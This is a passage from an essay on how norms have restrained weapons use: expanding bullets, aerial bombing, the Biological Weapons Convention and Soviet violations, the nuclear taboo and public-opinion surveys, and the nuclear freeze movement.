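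The delegates also argued about evidence. Paul von Bruns, a German professor at Tübingen, had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and reported terrible wounds. British critics replied that he had tested German soft-nosed big-game ammunition, which differed from the dum-dum. The American delegate William Crozier objected that nobody had shown the dum-dum itself to be needlessly cruel. Ardagh did not mention that arsenals in Britain held other expanding bullets that wounded much like the ones von Bruns had tested.

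Britain probably wanted those bullets for a European war. Like the St Petersburg Declaration, the proposed ban would have applied only to wars among its members, so Britain could have signed it and kept using dum-dums against colonial peoples. Ardagh wrote that he would have accepted a ban on these terms if he had been sure the standard British bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare". The British may also have worried that a ban among Europeans would discredit using the bullets everywhere else.

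### Rival interests and British reputation

British commentators suspected that the continental powers were using humanitarian language to take away a British advantage. An 1874 conference in Brussels supports their suspicion. Sweden proposed extending the St Petersburg ban to soft lead bullets, which also tend to expand in the body. The Prussian delegate objected that most continental armies used them and that replacing them would cost too much, and the proposal failed. By 1899 those armies had changed to hard-cased bullets and Britain alone was using the new expanding ones, so other governments would lose almost nothing by supporting a ban. Only Britain and the United States opposed it.

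Chas, in a study of the ban's origins, concludes that ethics and military interests both shaped it. Military interests explain much of how Britain's rivals voted, but not why Britain later gave in. Britain had not joined the ban when it went to war with the Boers of southern Africa in October 1899, so the declaration did not bind it. Its army nevertheless went back to ordinary bullets, and the *Daily Mail* praised the decision. Hardly any British newspapers defended the dum-dum during that war. Britain kept using expanding bullets in some places for a time, but it was careful about how it presented their use.

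Britain accepted the ban in 1907. Officials worried about the damage to its reputation, and the new Liberal government wanted to be known as a supporter of arms control. Some officers still wanted the bullet. For Britain's military delegates, the ban was an assurance game. They advised the government to sign only if every other state did, because they feared meeting an enemy with bullets of "high stopping efficiency" when their own troops had none.

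Hunters and police forces widely adopted expanding bullets after 1899, and many still prefer them because they stop a target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. American forces have used them in hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations. But they give armies only a modest advantage, since ordinary rifle bullets also cause severe wounds and armies have many other ways to kill. Suppose that, in the game set out earlier, a state gains only 1 by breaking the ban alone, loses 1.5 if only its rival breaks it and loses 0.5 if both do. If stigma subtracts 2 from the payoff of breaking the ban, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. When the gain was 4, the same stigma did not change the state's choice.

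The restraint may have had causes other than stigma. An enemy could quickly issue expanding bullets of its own, so any advantage might not last. The US Defense Department's law of war manual also mentions technical drawbacks, including the risk that weapons will malfunction. Neither point explains the change in British policy well, because rivals could already have copied the bullet in 1899 and British officers still wanted it in 1907. This is one of the better examples of stigma outweighing a real but small military advantage.

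The stigma also grew after the ban. Abbenhuis describes how "dum-dum" became an accusation that warring sides made against each other, even as the bullets became common in civilian life. A German postcard from about 1916 accused Germany's enemies of using them. An army that issued expanding bullets would have supplied its enemy with propaganda. The statute of the International Criminal Court now lists their use in war as a war crime. The United States never joined the 1899 declaration and denies that customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, prohibits all expanding bullets. Even so, its forces generally avoid them.

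### Five years without bombing

In 1899, delegates banned dropping explosives from balloons for only five years, so that they could then reconsider the question. Crews could not aim from a drifting balloon, but the delegates expected someone to build a steerable, more accurate one before long. Ardagh thought accurate bombing might even save lives by ending sieges sooner. He said hunger had killed more people than the Prussian guns during the siege of Paris in 1870–71.

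When governments returned to the question in 1907, their positions reflected how well they expected to do in the air. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban but now supported renewing it, because aircraft might threaten a country that relied on its navy for protection. France, Germany and Italy had made more progress with aircraft and opposed renewal. Too few states ratified the new ban for it to have much effect. Governments did extend the rule against bombarding undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", which included attacks from the air.

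An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane over Libya in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. Soon after the First World War began, a German airship attacked Liège in Belgium, missed its target and killed nine civilians. Germany went on to launch 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids against Britain, which killed about 1,400 people and did little military damage. Governments still felt they had to justify such raids. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France said the factories were making poison gas.

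### Rules for targets between the wars

The bombing of 1914–18 achieved little, but it convinced some officers that heavier bombing would achieve a great deal. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet predicted that people under air attack would rise up and demand an end to the war. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing did 20 times as much damage to morale as to property. Armies had tried gas on a large scale and found it disappointing, but nobody had yet tried to destroy a country's cities from the air, so air forces could go on expecting decisive results.

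In 1923 a commission of legal experts drew up the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which governments never adopted. The rules allowed air forces to bomb only military targets and prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. If crews could not hit a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately, they were not allowed to bomb it. Near the front, however, they could bomb a town if they had good reason to think that the troops concentrated there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

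At the disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed the much simpler measure of abolishing all bombers. Some delegates objected that a state could turn its airliners into bombers, so states that kept the ban could not be sure they were safe. The conference rejected the plan. European governments had also used bombing to put down rebellions in their colonies.

Bombing horrified the public. After German and Italian aircraft destroyed much of the Basque town of Guernica in 1937, the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians. Its 1938 resolution required air forces to aim at identifiable military targets and to avoid hitting nearby civilians through negligence. When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European governments to promise not to bomb civilians or undefended cities as long as their enemies also refrained. Britain, France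 and Germany agreed.

### From restraint to the bombing of cities

Germany bombed Poland heavily as soon as it invaded. Poland had little ability to retaliate and made only one air attack on Germany, against a factory. Britain could retaliate, and Germany treated it more carefully. Hitler forbade air attacks on British naval forces unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but held back from bombing targets on land. Over the following year, the two countries escalated in stages to bombing each other's cities.

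| Date | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Germany bombs Warsaw | The rules protected only undefended cities, and Warsaw had defences |
| May 1940 | Britain begins bombing oil, rail and industrial sites in Germany | Germany had bombed Rotterdam |
| Summer 1940 | Germany bombs British airfields and aircraft factories | They were military targets |
| 24 August 1940 | German crews bomb central London | They had lost their way at night |
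| Late August 1940 | Britain bombs Berlin | Retaliation for London |
| From September 1940 | Germany bombs London and other cities | Retaliation for Berlin |

The attack on Rotterdam killed about 1,000 people, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead, and Britain expanded its bombing in response. British crews were supposed to hit factories and railways, but they aimed so poorly that they bombed whole cities. German commanders still had orders that summer to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths, and Hitler kept the decision on "terror attacks" for himself. After the raids on London and Berlin, both governments gave up trying to spare civilians. By one estimate, British and American bombing killed more than 600,000 people in Germany, without causing the collapse in morale that Douhet had predicted.

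### Why the partial rules failed

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the different outcomes for gas and bombing largely to the clarity of the rules. "No gas" was a focal point, but a rule about targets left each side to judge what the other had aimed at. People in a bombed city could see the damage but not the pilots' orders, and a bombing by a lost crew looked much like a deliberate attack. Leaders could also keep gas in depots, but they had to send bombers out and trust the crews to find their targets at night.

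Such mistakes are especially dangerous when the two sides hold back for fear of retaliation. Suppose that each night of bombing carries a 2 per cent chance of a serious mistake and that the first mistake ends restraint. Restraint will then last 50 nights on average, even if both governments want to keep it.

Mistakes alone do not explain why restraint on bombing weakened, since the isolated gas incidents in Poland did not start a gas war. Few armies were ready to fight with gas, but the Royal Air Force had spent years preparing for long-range bombing. When restraint began to weaken, Britain already had the aircraft and doctrine for a bombing campaign.

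The military value of bombing also helps explain why the rules on it were so unclear. Governments wanted to be able to bomb factories, ports and railway stations, which stand in or near cities. Abolishing bombers would have been a clear rule, but governments rejected it. The rules on gas might have become just as unclear if governments had followed the experts at Washington, who wanted to forbid its use only against cities. States usually accept a clear rule only if they can do without the weapon entirely.

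### What the failed rules left behind

Supporters of early regulation reply that the rules on bombing gave later lawyers something to build on. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions finally set agreed limits on air attacks against targets on land. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions to spare them, much as the 1923 rules and the League's resolution had done. Watts counted 174 states that had ratified it by 2015, not including the United States. The older texts probably made the Protocol easier to write. Governments also remembered ruined cities and, by the 1970s, had more accurate weapons, which made it easier to promise such precautions.

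Efforts to restrict bombing did little for people bombed before 1977. The pledges of 1939 may have delayed attacks on British and German cities by some months, but fear of retaliation could have had the same effect. The pledges did not protect Warsaw. In 1963 a Tokyo court relied partly on the 1923 rules when it found that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been illegal, but it awarded no damages to the survivors who had brought the case. Even the Protocol allows attacks that kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

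## Biological weapons and a ban without inspection

Biological weapons spread disease-causing microbes or toxins, which are poisons that some living things produce. In 1969 the United States decided it did not need them. In 1972 governments agreed on the first treaty to ban possession of a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

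The Geneva Protocol had outlawed the use of germs in war, but governments could still make and store them. During the Second World War, Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China, and the United States began its own biological weapons programme. American researchers later exposed army volunteers to Q fever, a bacterial disease, and dropped light bulbs filled with simulated agents in the New York subway.

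### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Public criticism of the American chemical and biological programmes grew during the Vietnam War. As Wampler (2001) recounts in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, expected more criticism and in April 1969 asked for the first review in more than 15 years.

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, summarised the results in a memo of 17 November 1969, which Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. Supporters argued that the weapons helped deter a biological attack and gave the president another option in war. They also thought that agents that made people ill, usually without killing them, could be useful in an amphibious invasion. Opponents replied that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack and that nobody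 could be sure how well germs would work or how far they would spread. They also argued that using germs first could escalate a war and that most nations would consider it illegal. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep only defensive research.

When Nixon met his advisers the next day, his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, pointed out that an attack might take two weeks to make anyone ill and that retaliation in kind might take another two. Laird said biological weapons had no deterrent value. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep them. He said the weapons cost only $7 million a year, and the factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days but would take two or three years to reopen if it closed. But he also said the country's stocks amounted to pounds, not tons, and later in the meeting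 he conceded that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

A cheap way to kill large numbers of people could also help poorer states more than it helped a nuclear power. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* considers it plausible that American planners feared such states would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". That fear would have given the United States a reason to discredit biological weapons even if they worked. Kissinger's memo does not include it among its arguments, so the evidence for it comes mainly from later accounts.

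According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. He also discussed the subject with Kissinger after they met by chance at an airport, and then gave him studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use. *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson*, Digital Watch's summary of a much later talk, describes how he put ethical concerns to officials in terms of national security and warned that small countries could afford such weapons. He worked more by changing what officials thought they would gain from the weapons than by threatening them with disgrace.

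On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological warfare and asked the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks. His formal order, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still let laboratories study offensive uses of germs where planning defences required it.

### Moral pressure and low utility

Critics had attacked chemical and biological weapons together, but Nixon gave up only the biological weapons, which most of his advisers thought were of little use. He kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation and went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Moral pressure alone therefore cannot explain his choice, since it also applied to the weapons he kept.

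Moral pressure did help to start the review. Without that pressure, the biological programme might have continued for years, because it was cheap and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep it. On the evening before the meeting, Laird told Kissinger that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone". In the meeting he complained that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He wanted the government to treat the two separately, and giving up the less useful weapon might help him defend chemical weapons.

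Nixon also expected political credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved this. The stigma against germ weapons had made renouncing them popular, and the United States gave up little by doing so because they had low military value.

It is less certain how low that value really was. Nixon said that biological weapons could cause global epidemics, but the reviewer in *Issues in Science and Technology* objects that none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a large scale, but in 2010 a researcher whose e-mail is in the Meselson Archive could find no record of whether those results had reached the White House. Nixon may have believed that the weapons were unreliable, or he may have known that they worked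 and wanted to discourage others from building them.

The renunciation at first left out toxins, and Nixon added them in February 1970. The interviewer in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits this decision to Meselson alone. Meselson faced little military resistance, because the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the programme's toxins, an incapacitating agent, was worth developing further.

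### What the Convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban also covers equipment for delivering such agents in war, and members may not transfer the agents or equipment to others. The main article does not mention use, but members later agreed that the Convention prohibits it too.

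This rule depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Much of the work is the same in both cases. The same fermenters can produce vaccines or weapons, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days. An inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory therefore has to work out what it is for.

A 1969 British draft treaty provided for UN investigations of suspected breaches but no routine inspections on members' territory. Philip Farley, of the US arms control agency, told Nixon's meeting that an inspection scheme would be hard to devise. Some American officials worried that supporting the draft would make it harder to demand inspections in other treaties. The Soviet Union strongly resisted foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War.

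The final treaty lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the four other permanent members could veto an investigation. The lack of inspections seemed an acceptable risk to the United States, which had already decided to give up its own biological weapons whatever other countries did and relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The low military value of biological weapons made the ban acceptable, but it also made enforcement seem less important.

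Nixon gave up the American stocks of biological weapons more than two years before anyone signed the Convention. CSIS credits the Convention with leading states to destroy their arsenals, but in the United States the decision came first. The Convention made that decision a legal commitment that later presidents would find harder to reverse.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In 1973–74, soon after it signed the Convention, its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Prominent scientists had persuaded the leaders that new genetic engineering methods could produce better weapons and that Soviet biology was falling behind.

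According to Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, the Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, including those in military laboratories. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and tried to make bacteria that would resist antibiotics. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. The American stockpile at the time of Nixon's decision included about 90 kilograms of anthrax.

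In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but they could not prove it without access to the site. Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, thought for years that the Soviet explanation was plausible.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* calls it the deadliest confirmed laboratory leak in history.

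Defectors did more than scientific detective work to expose the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence agencies had suspected. The American and British governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, and a joint team visited several sites in 1991. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That same year, Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its biological facilities, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the main military laboratories.

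Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the United States was cheating too. Alibek said he believed this until he visited American facilities in late 1991 and found no weapons programme. Wampler gives some reasons for this suspicion. A retired American general had said in 1964 that germs could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and Nixon's order left room for research into offensive uses. In 1975, a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of the ban.

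Wampler thinks that such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They may well have helped the programme continue, but the news about the CIA came after the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, so it cannot explain that decision. Soviet officials who wanted the weapons also had good reason to believe the worst about their rival. Without inspections in either country, the United States had no convincing way to show that it had stopped.

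### When a breach can stay hidden

A state that breaks a norm in secret suffers the stigma only if someone finds out. In the game set out earlier, a stigma cost of 6 was enough to restrain a state whatever its rival did. Suppose the same payoffs apply to building a weapon in secret, and the state puts its chance of exposure at *q*, so that its expected stigma cost is 6*q*. If the state believes its rival is keeping the ban, the expected cost must be at least 4 to restrain it, so *q* must be at least 67 per cent. If it believes its rival is cheating, the expected cost must be at least 5, and *q* at least 83 per cent. With an even chance of exposure, the expected cost is only 3, and the state cheats in either case.

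The Soviet Union kept most of its programme hidden for about 15 years. Even when Western governments learned of it, they limited Soviet embarrassment because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters. The norm led Soviet leaders to sign the Convention and lie about Sverdlovsk, but it was too weak to make them end the programme. South Africa also ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s although it had joined the Convention, and Iraq produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons after signing the Convention but before ratifying it.

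Yet known violations are rare. Some 189 states have joined the Convention, and in recent years the US government has accused only Russia and North Korea of having active offensive programmes, which both deny. Scharre and Lamberth count the biological ban among the most successful arms control agreements, despite its violators. Nobody can be sure how many programmes remain undiscovered, but a state would find it hard to hide one as large as the Soviet Union's for ever.

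No government boasts of having biological weapons, although several publicly display their nuclear missiles. This secrecy limits what a state can gain from biological weapons, because a secret weapon may help in a war but cannot deter anyone who does not know about it. A poor state that wanted a cheap deterrent would have to hint that it had one, and would then risk sanctions or attack. The norm against biological weapons may therefore have made them less valuable to the poor states that worried American planners in 1969.

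Low military value could also explain much of the restraint, since germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own people. The effect of low military value is harder to separate from that of the norm than it was for gas, because armies have little experience of biological warfare. The norm probably gives most governments one more reason to avoid a weapon they already doubt, but the Soviet case shows that it has little effect when leaders are convinced of the weapon's value.

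### Attempts to add verification

Since the late 1980s, the Convention's members have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks of disease, but many submit none, and nobody routinely checks those submitted. In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol to add inspections like those for chemical weapons. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The Bush administration doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and feared that inspections would expose defensive research and companies' secrets.

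Iraq's record supports part of that argument. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had much wider powers than inspectors under the Convention would probably get, yet Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But the inspectors did eventually uncover the programme. Even a much weaker system could make cheating harder, because a state would have to hide its work from regular inspectors as well as from spies.

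Members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the Convention, including its provisions on compliance and verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but the group works by consensus and missed that date. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might help analysts spot suspicious purchases or research, but it cannot replace access to a closed military laboratory.

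The group was still meeting in Geneva in December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told it that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He warned that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any new system should cover threats to agriculture and materials as well as human disease.

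## Nuclear weapons: limits on use but not on possession

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The world's arsenals have shrunk by about four-fifths since the mid-1980s, but nine states still have nuclear weapons. Nixon could give up biological weapons partly because he kept the nuclear arsenal, which can destroy a country within hours and has no real substitute as a deterrent. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have therefore had to oppose the weapon with the greatest strategic value, and they have had different degrees of success in limiting its use, numbers and possession.

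### The nuclear taboo

In the 1950s, American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get them. Two years later, Lieutenant General James Gavin wrote that nuclear weapons would become conventional because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle.

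Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes the failure of these predictions to a nuclear taboo, which she defines as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, not the record of non-use. It has never covered owning the weapons or preparing to use them. Its legal basis is uncertain. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake.

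Tannenwald argues that the taboo grew partly against American wishes. The United States wanted the freedom to rely on nuclear weapons for its security, so it resisted every proposal to ban their use. Protest movements, the United Nations and states without the weapons pressed for a ban. Public fear grew after 1954, when fallout from an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to Tannenwald, the strategic stalemate between the superpowers began to matter only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed. But fear of retaliation could have restrained the United States before the stalemate, because the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and could threaten America's allies in Europe well before it could destroy the United States.

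Schelling thought the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was a natural focal point. Tannenwald replies that people had to create the line and then defend it as engineers designed smaller nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the US Army fielded a nuclear warhead with a yield of about 20 tons of TNT, far less than a large conventional air raid could deliver. Someone who cared only about the amount of destruction would have had no reason to treat that warhead differently from conventional weapons.

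### Deterrence and caution

Deterrence explains much of the restraint without any taboo. Suppose a nuclear strike is worth 4 to a state if nobody retaliates and −100 if the victim or its ally does. If the chance of retaliation is *r*, the expected payoff is 4(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, which is negative once *r* exceeds about 4 per cent. Almost any leader would hold back against a nuclear-armed enemy, even without moral objections. If the enemy has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, *r* is close to zero, so restraint requires something else to outweigh the gain of 4.

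The wars the United States fought against states without nuclear weapons are therefore the most informative. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald examines American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991, and concludes that the taboo repeatedly dissuaded leaders from using the bomb. Some direct evidence of moral reluctance comes from President Truman, who told his cabinet the day after the bombing of Nagasaki that he had stopped further atomic attacks because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

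In Korea, however, American commanders had few good targets for atomic bombs and wanted to save a limited stockpile for a possible war in Europe. They also worried that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening. The Soviet Union and China supported North Vietnam, so a nuclear strike there carried some risk of a wider war. In 1991 General Colin Powell had his staff work out how many small nuclear weapons it would take to destroy an Iraqi division, and he turned against the idea when he saw the number. The United States was not fighting for its survival in any of these wars and had a great deal of conventional firepower, so a moderate stigma, together with these practical concerns, could have been enough to prevent nuclear use.

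The political scientist T. V. Paul calls this restraint a tradition of non-use, which is weaker than a taboo. He argues that leaders hold back because a first strike would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Such leaders might still use the weapon if the benefits were large enough. The behaviour of nuclear-armed states fits this view better than a taboo in one respect, since they keep detailed war plans and most of them reserve the right to strike first. But their records may understate moral feeling, because officials who think colleagues will dismiss an emotional objection have a reason to present it as a strategic one.

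The two accounts also overlap. A first strike sets a precedent only if people see nuclear weapons as different from other bombs, and the protesters of the 1950s helped make them seem different. Leaders who now hold back for purely practical reasons may be trying to avoid consequences that earlier campaigners helped create.

Russia's war in Ukraine has put both under strain. Since 2022, Russian leaders have repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, but they have not done so. China, whose trade Russia badly needs, publicly opposed nuclear use, and the United States privately warned of severe consequences. A nuclear strike on scattered Ukrainian troops might also have gained Russia little. Nobody outside the Russian leadership can say which of these considerations mattered most.

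### Survey experiments

Survey researchers can change one condition at a time, whereas historical records show only what a few leaders decided under particular conditions. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and the United States could attack the site with nuclear or conventional missiles. The nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, and the researchers varied the conventional strike's chance.

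Sagan and Valentino then gave survey respondents a harder choice, modelled on the one Truman faced in 1945. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* describes a ground war with Iran in which another 20,000 Americans would die. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. The polling company YouGov put the questions to a representative sample of 620 Americans in July 2015, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*.

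*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reused the Iranian scenario with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. It varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention American deaths.

| Study | Alternative to the nuclear strike | Civilians the strike would kill | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
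| Press and colleagues | Conventional strike, 90% chance of success | Same as conventional strike | About 19% |
| Press and colleagues | Conventional strike, 45% chance of success | Same as conventional strike | About half |
| Sagan and Valentino | Ground war, 20,000 American deaths | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Ground war, 20,000 American deaths | 2 million | Just under half |
| Slovic and colleagues | Ground war, American deaths not mentioned | 100,000 | 13.8% |
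| Slovic and colleagues | Ground war, 40,000 American deaths | 100,000 | 50% |
| Slovic and colleagues | Ground war, 40,000 American deaths | 2 million | 35.9% |

More people would accept a nuclear strike than would choose one. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that just over 59 per cent of Sagan and Valentino's respondents would back a president who ordered either strike on Iran. In another version of the survey, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, remain as a purely spiritual leader. More than 40 per cent still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians. A writer in War on the Rocks took this as a sign of a hunger for vengeance, since the bomb was no longer needed to end the war.

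Slovic and colleagues also found that attitudes to punishment predicted support for a nuclear strike. They asked about eight opinions, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held at least five of these opinions were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who held one or none. More than 40 per cent of the most punitive group would kill 100,000 or even 2 million civilians to save 100 American soldiers.

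How the researchers presented the options also mattered. Some people first saw only the strike that would kill 2 million. When the researchers added the smaller strike as an option, more of these people chose to use a nuclear weapon. A leader who wanted public support could therefore present a terrible attack as the moderate choice.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. The scenarios leave out retaliation and, for the most part, the reaction of allies, so respondents had little reason besides moral aversion to reject the bomb. That aversion was enough for most people when American losses were small, but not for about half of them when losses were large. Support was lower in the 2024 survey than in 2015, reaching 50 per cent only with twice as many American deaths. Opinion may have changed, but Slovic and colleagues recruited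 paid volunteers from an online panel, and the difference between the samples could also explain the lower support.

Many of the same citizens want to eliminate nuclear weapons. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons found in 2022 that 65 per cent of Americans wanted to do so through the UN treaty that bans them. A person can, without contradiction, want every country to disarm and want their own country to use the bomb while it still has one.

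In 2025 Sagan and Valentino tested which arguments reduce support for a nuclear strike, showing each respondent arguments on both sides, as in a real debate. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that moral and legal arguments had little effect once people had read the replies. The warning that an American strike would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies kept its effect. This result is closer to Paul's tradition of caution than to Tannenwald's taboo. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, reports that reminders of the law or of the weapons' inhumane effects reduce support, even in scenarios designed to encourage it. Both findings could hold if moral arguments reduce support but lose most of their effect once people read the replies.

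### Why leaders may be more reluctant than voters

Defenders of the taboo reply that leaders' attitudes matter more than voters', because voters do not order nuclear strikes. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) reports parallel experiments in which military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant than the American public to use nuclear weapons. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf) reports a similar gap between British members of parliament and citizens.

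Leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons may come more from knowledge than from morality. Logan also found that members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons answered more like the officers. Someone who has studied how a nuclear war could escalate can fear starting one even without a moral taboo.

Voters can also influence leaders. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which British parliamentarians and British and American government employees were more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a state without nuclear weapons when they read that the public supported it. In a long and bloody war, voters like those in Sagan and Valentino's survey could weaken the restraint of officials like those in Logan's.

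Soldiers would also have to carry out the order. In June 2025, during the Israeli and American strikes on Iran, researchers surveyed 750 American veterans and serving personnel. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that 44 per cent would obey an order to help bomb a city with nuclear weapons, while 42 per cent would refuse. Carpenter, who directs the laboratory that ran the survey, thinks the taboo may be getting stronger. However, people risk nothing by refusing a hypothetical order, and military training and discipline are meant to make real refusals rare.

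### What the freeze movement demanded

While one line of protest helped to stigmatise the use of nuclear weapons, another tried to limit their number. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was short enough to print on a ballot paper. It also avoided the question of how many missiles of one kind were worth how many of another, which slowed most arms talks.

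The movement grew quickly. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, recalls that a million people marched to Central Park in New York in June 1982, and that more than 11 million Americans voted for a freeze in local referenda that year. Cortright, who took part in the movement, argues that activists tend to underrate what they achieved.

President Ronald Reagan rejected the proposal. His administration argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead in Europe, where the Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles, and would remove any reason for Moscow to accept cuts. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983. Reagan kept expanding the arsenal and won re-election by a landslide in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze.

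The movement had more effect on how Reagan talked and on what Congress would fund. In April 1982 he told protesters against nuclear war "I'm with you" and said nobody could win such a war. Talks on long-range weapons opened two months later. Cortright attributes this softer tone to the popularity of the freeze, and the protests very likely had some influence on it. But Reagan had already disliked nuclear weapons for years. A war scare in November 1983, when Soviet officials reacted with alarm to a NATO exercise, also seems to have shaken him.

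Congress limited the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, to 50 in silos, down from the 200 originally planned. Activists had lobbied hard against the missile, with help from members of Congress who simply thought nobody had found a safe place to put it. Later in the decade, activists began a campaign to cut off money for nuclear tests, and the campaign succeeded in 1992. By then the Cold War was over and the tests were less valuable to the United States.

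### The road to the 1987 treaty

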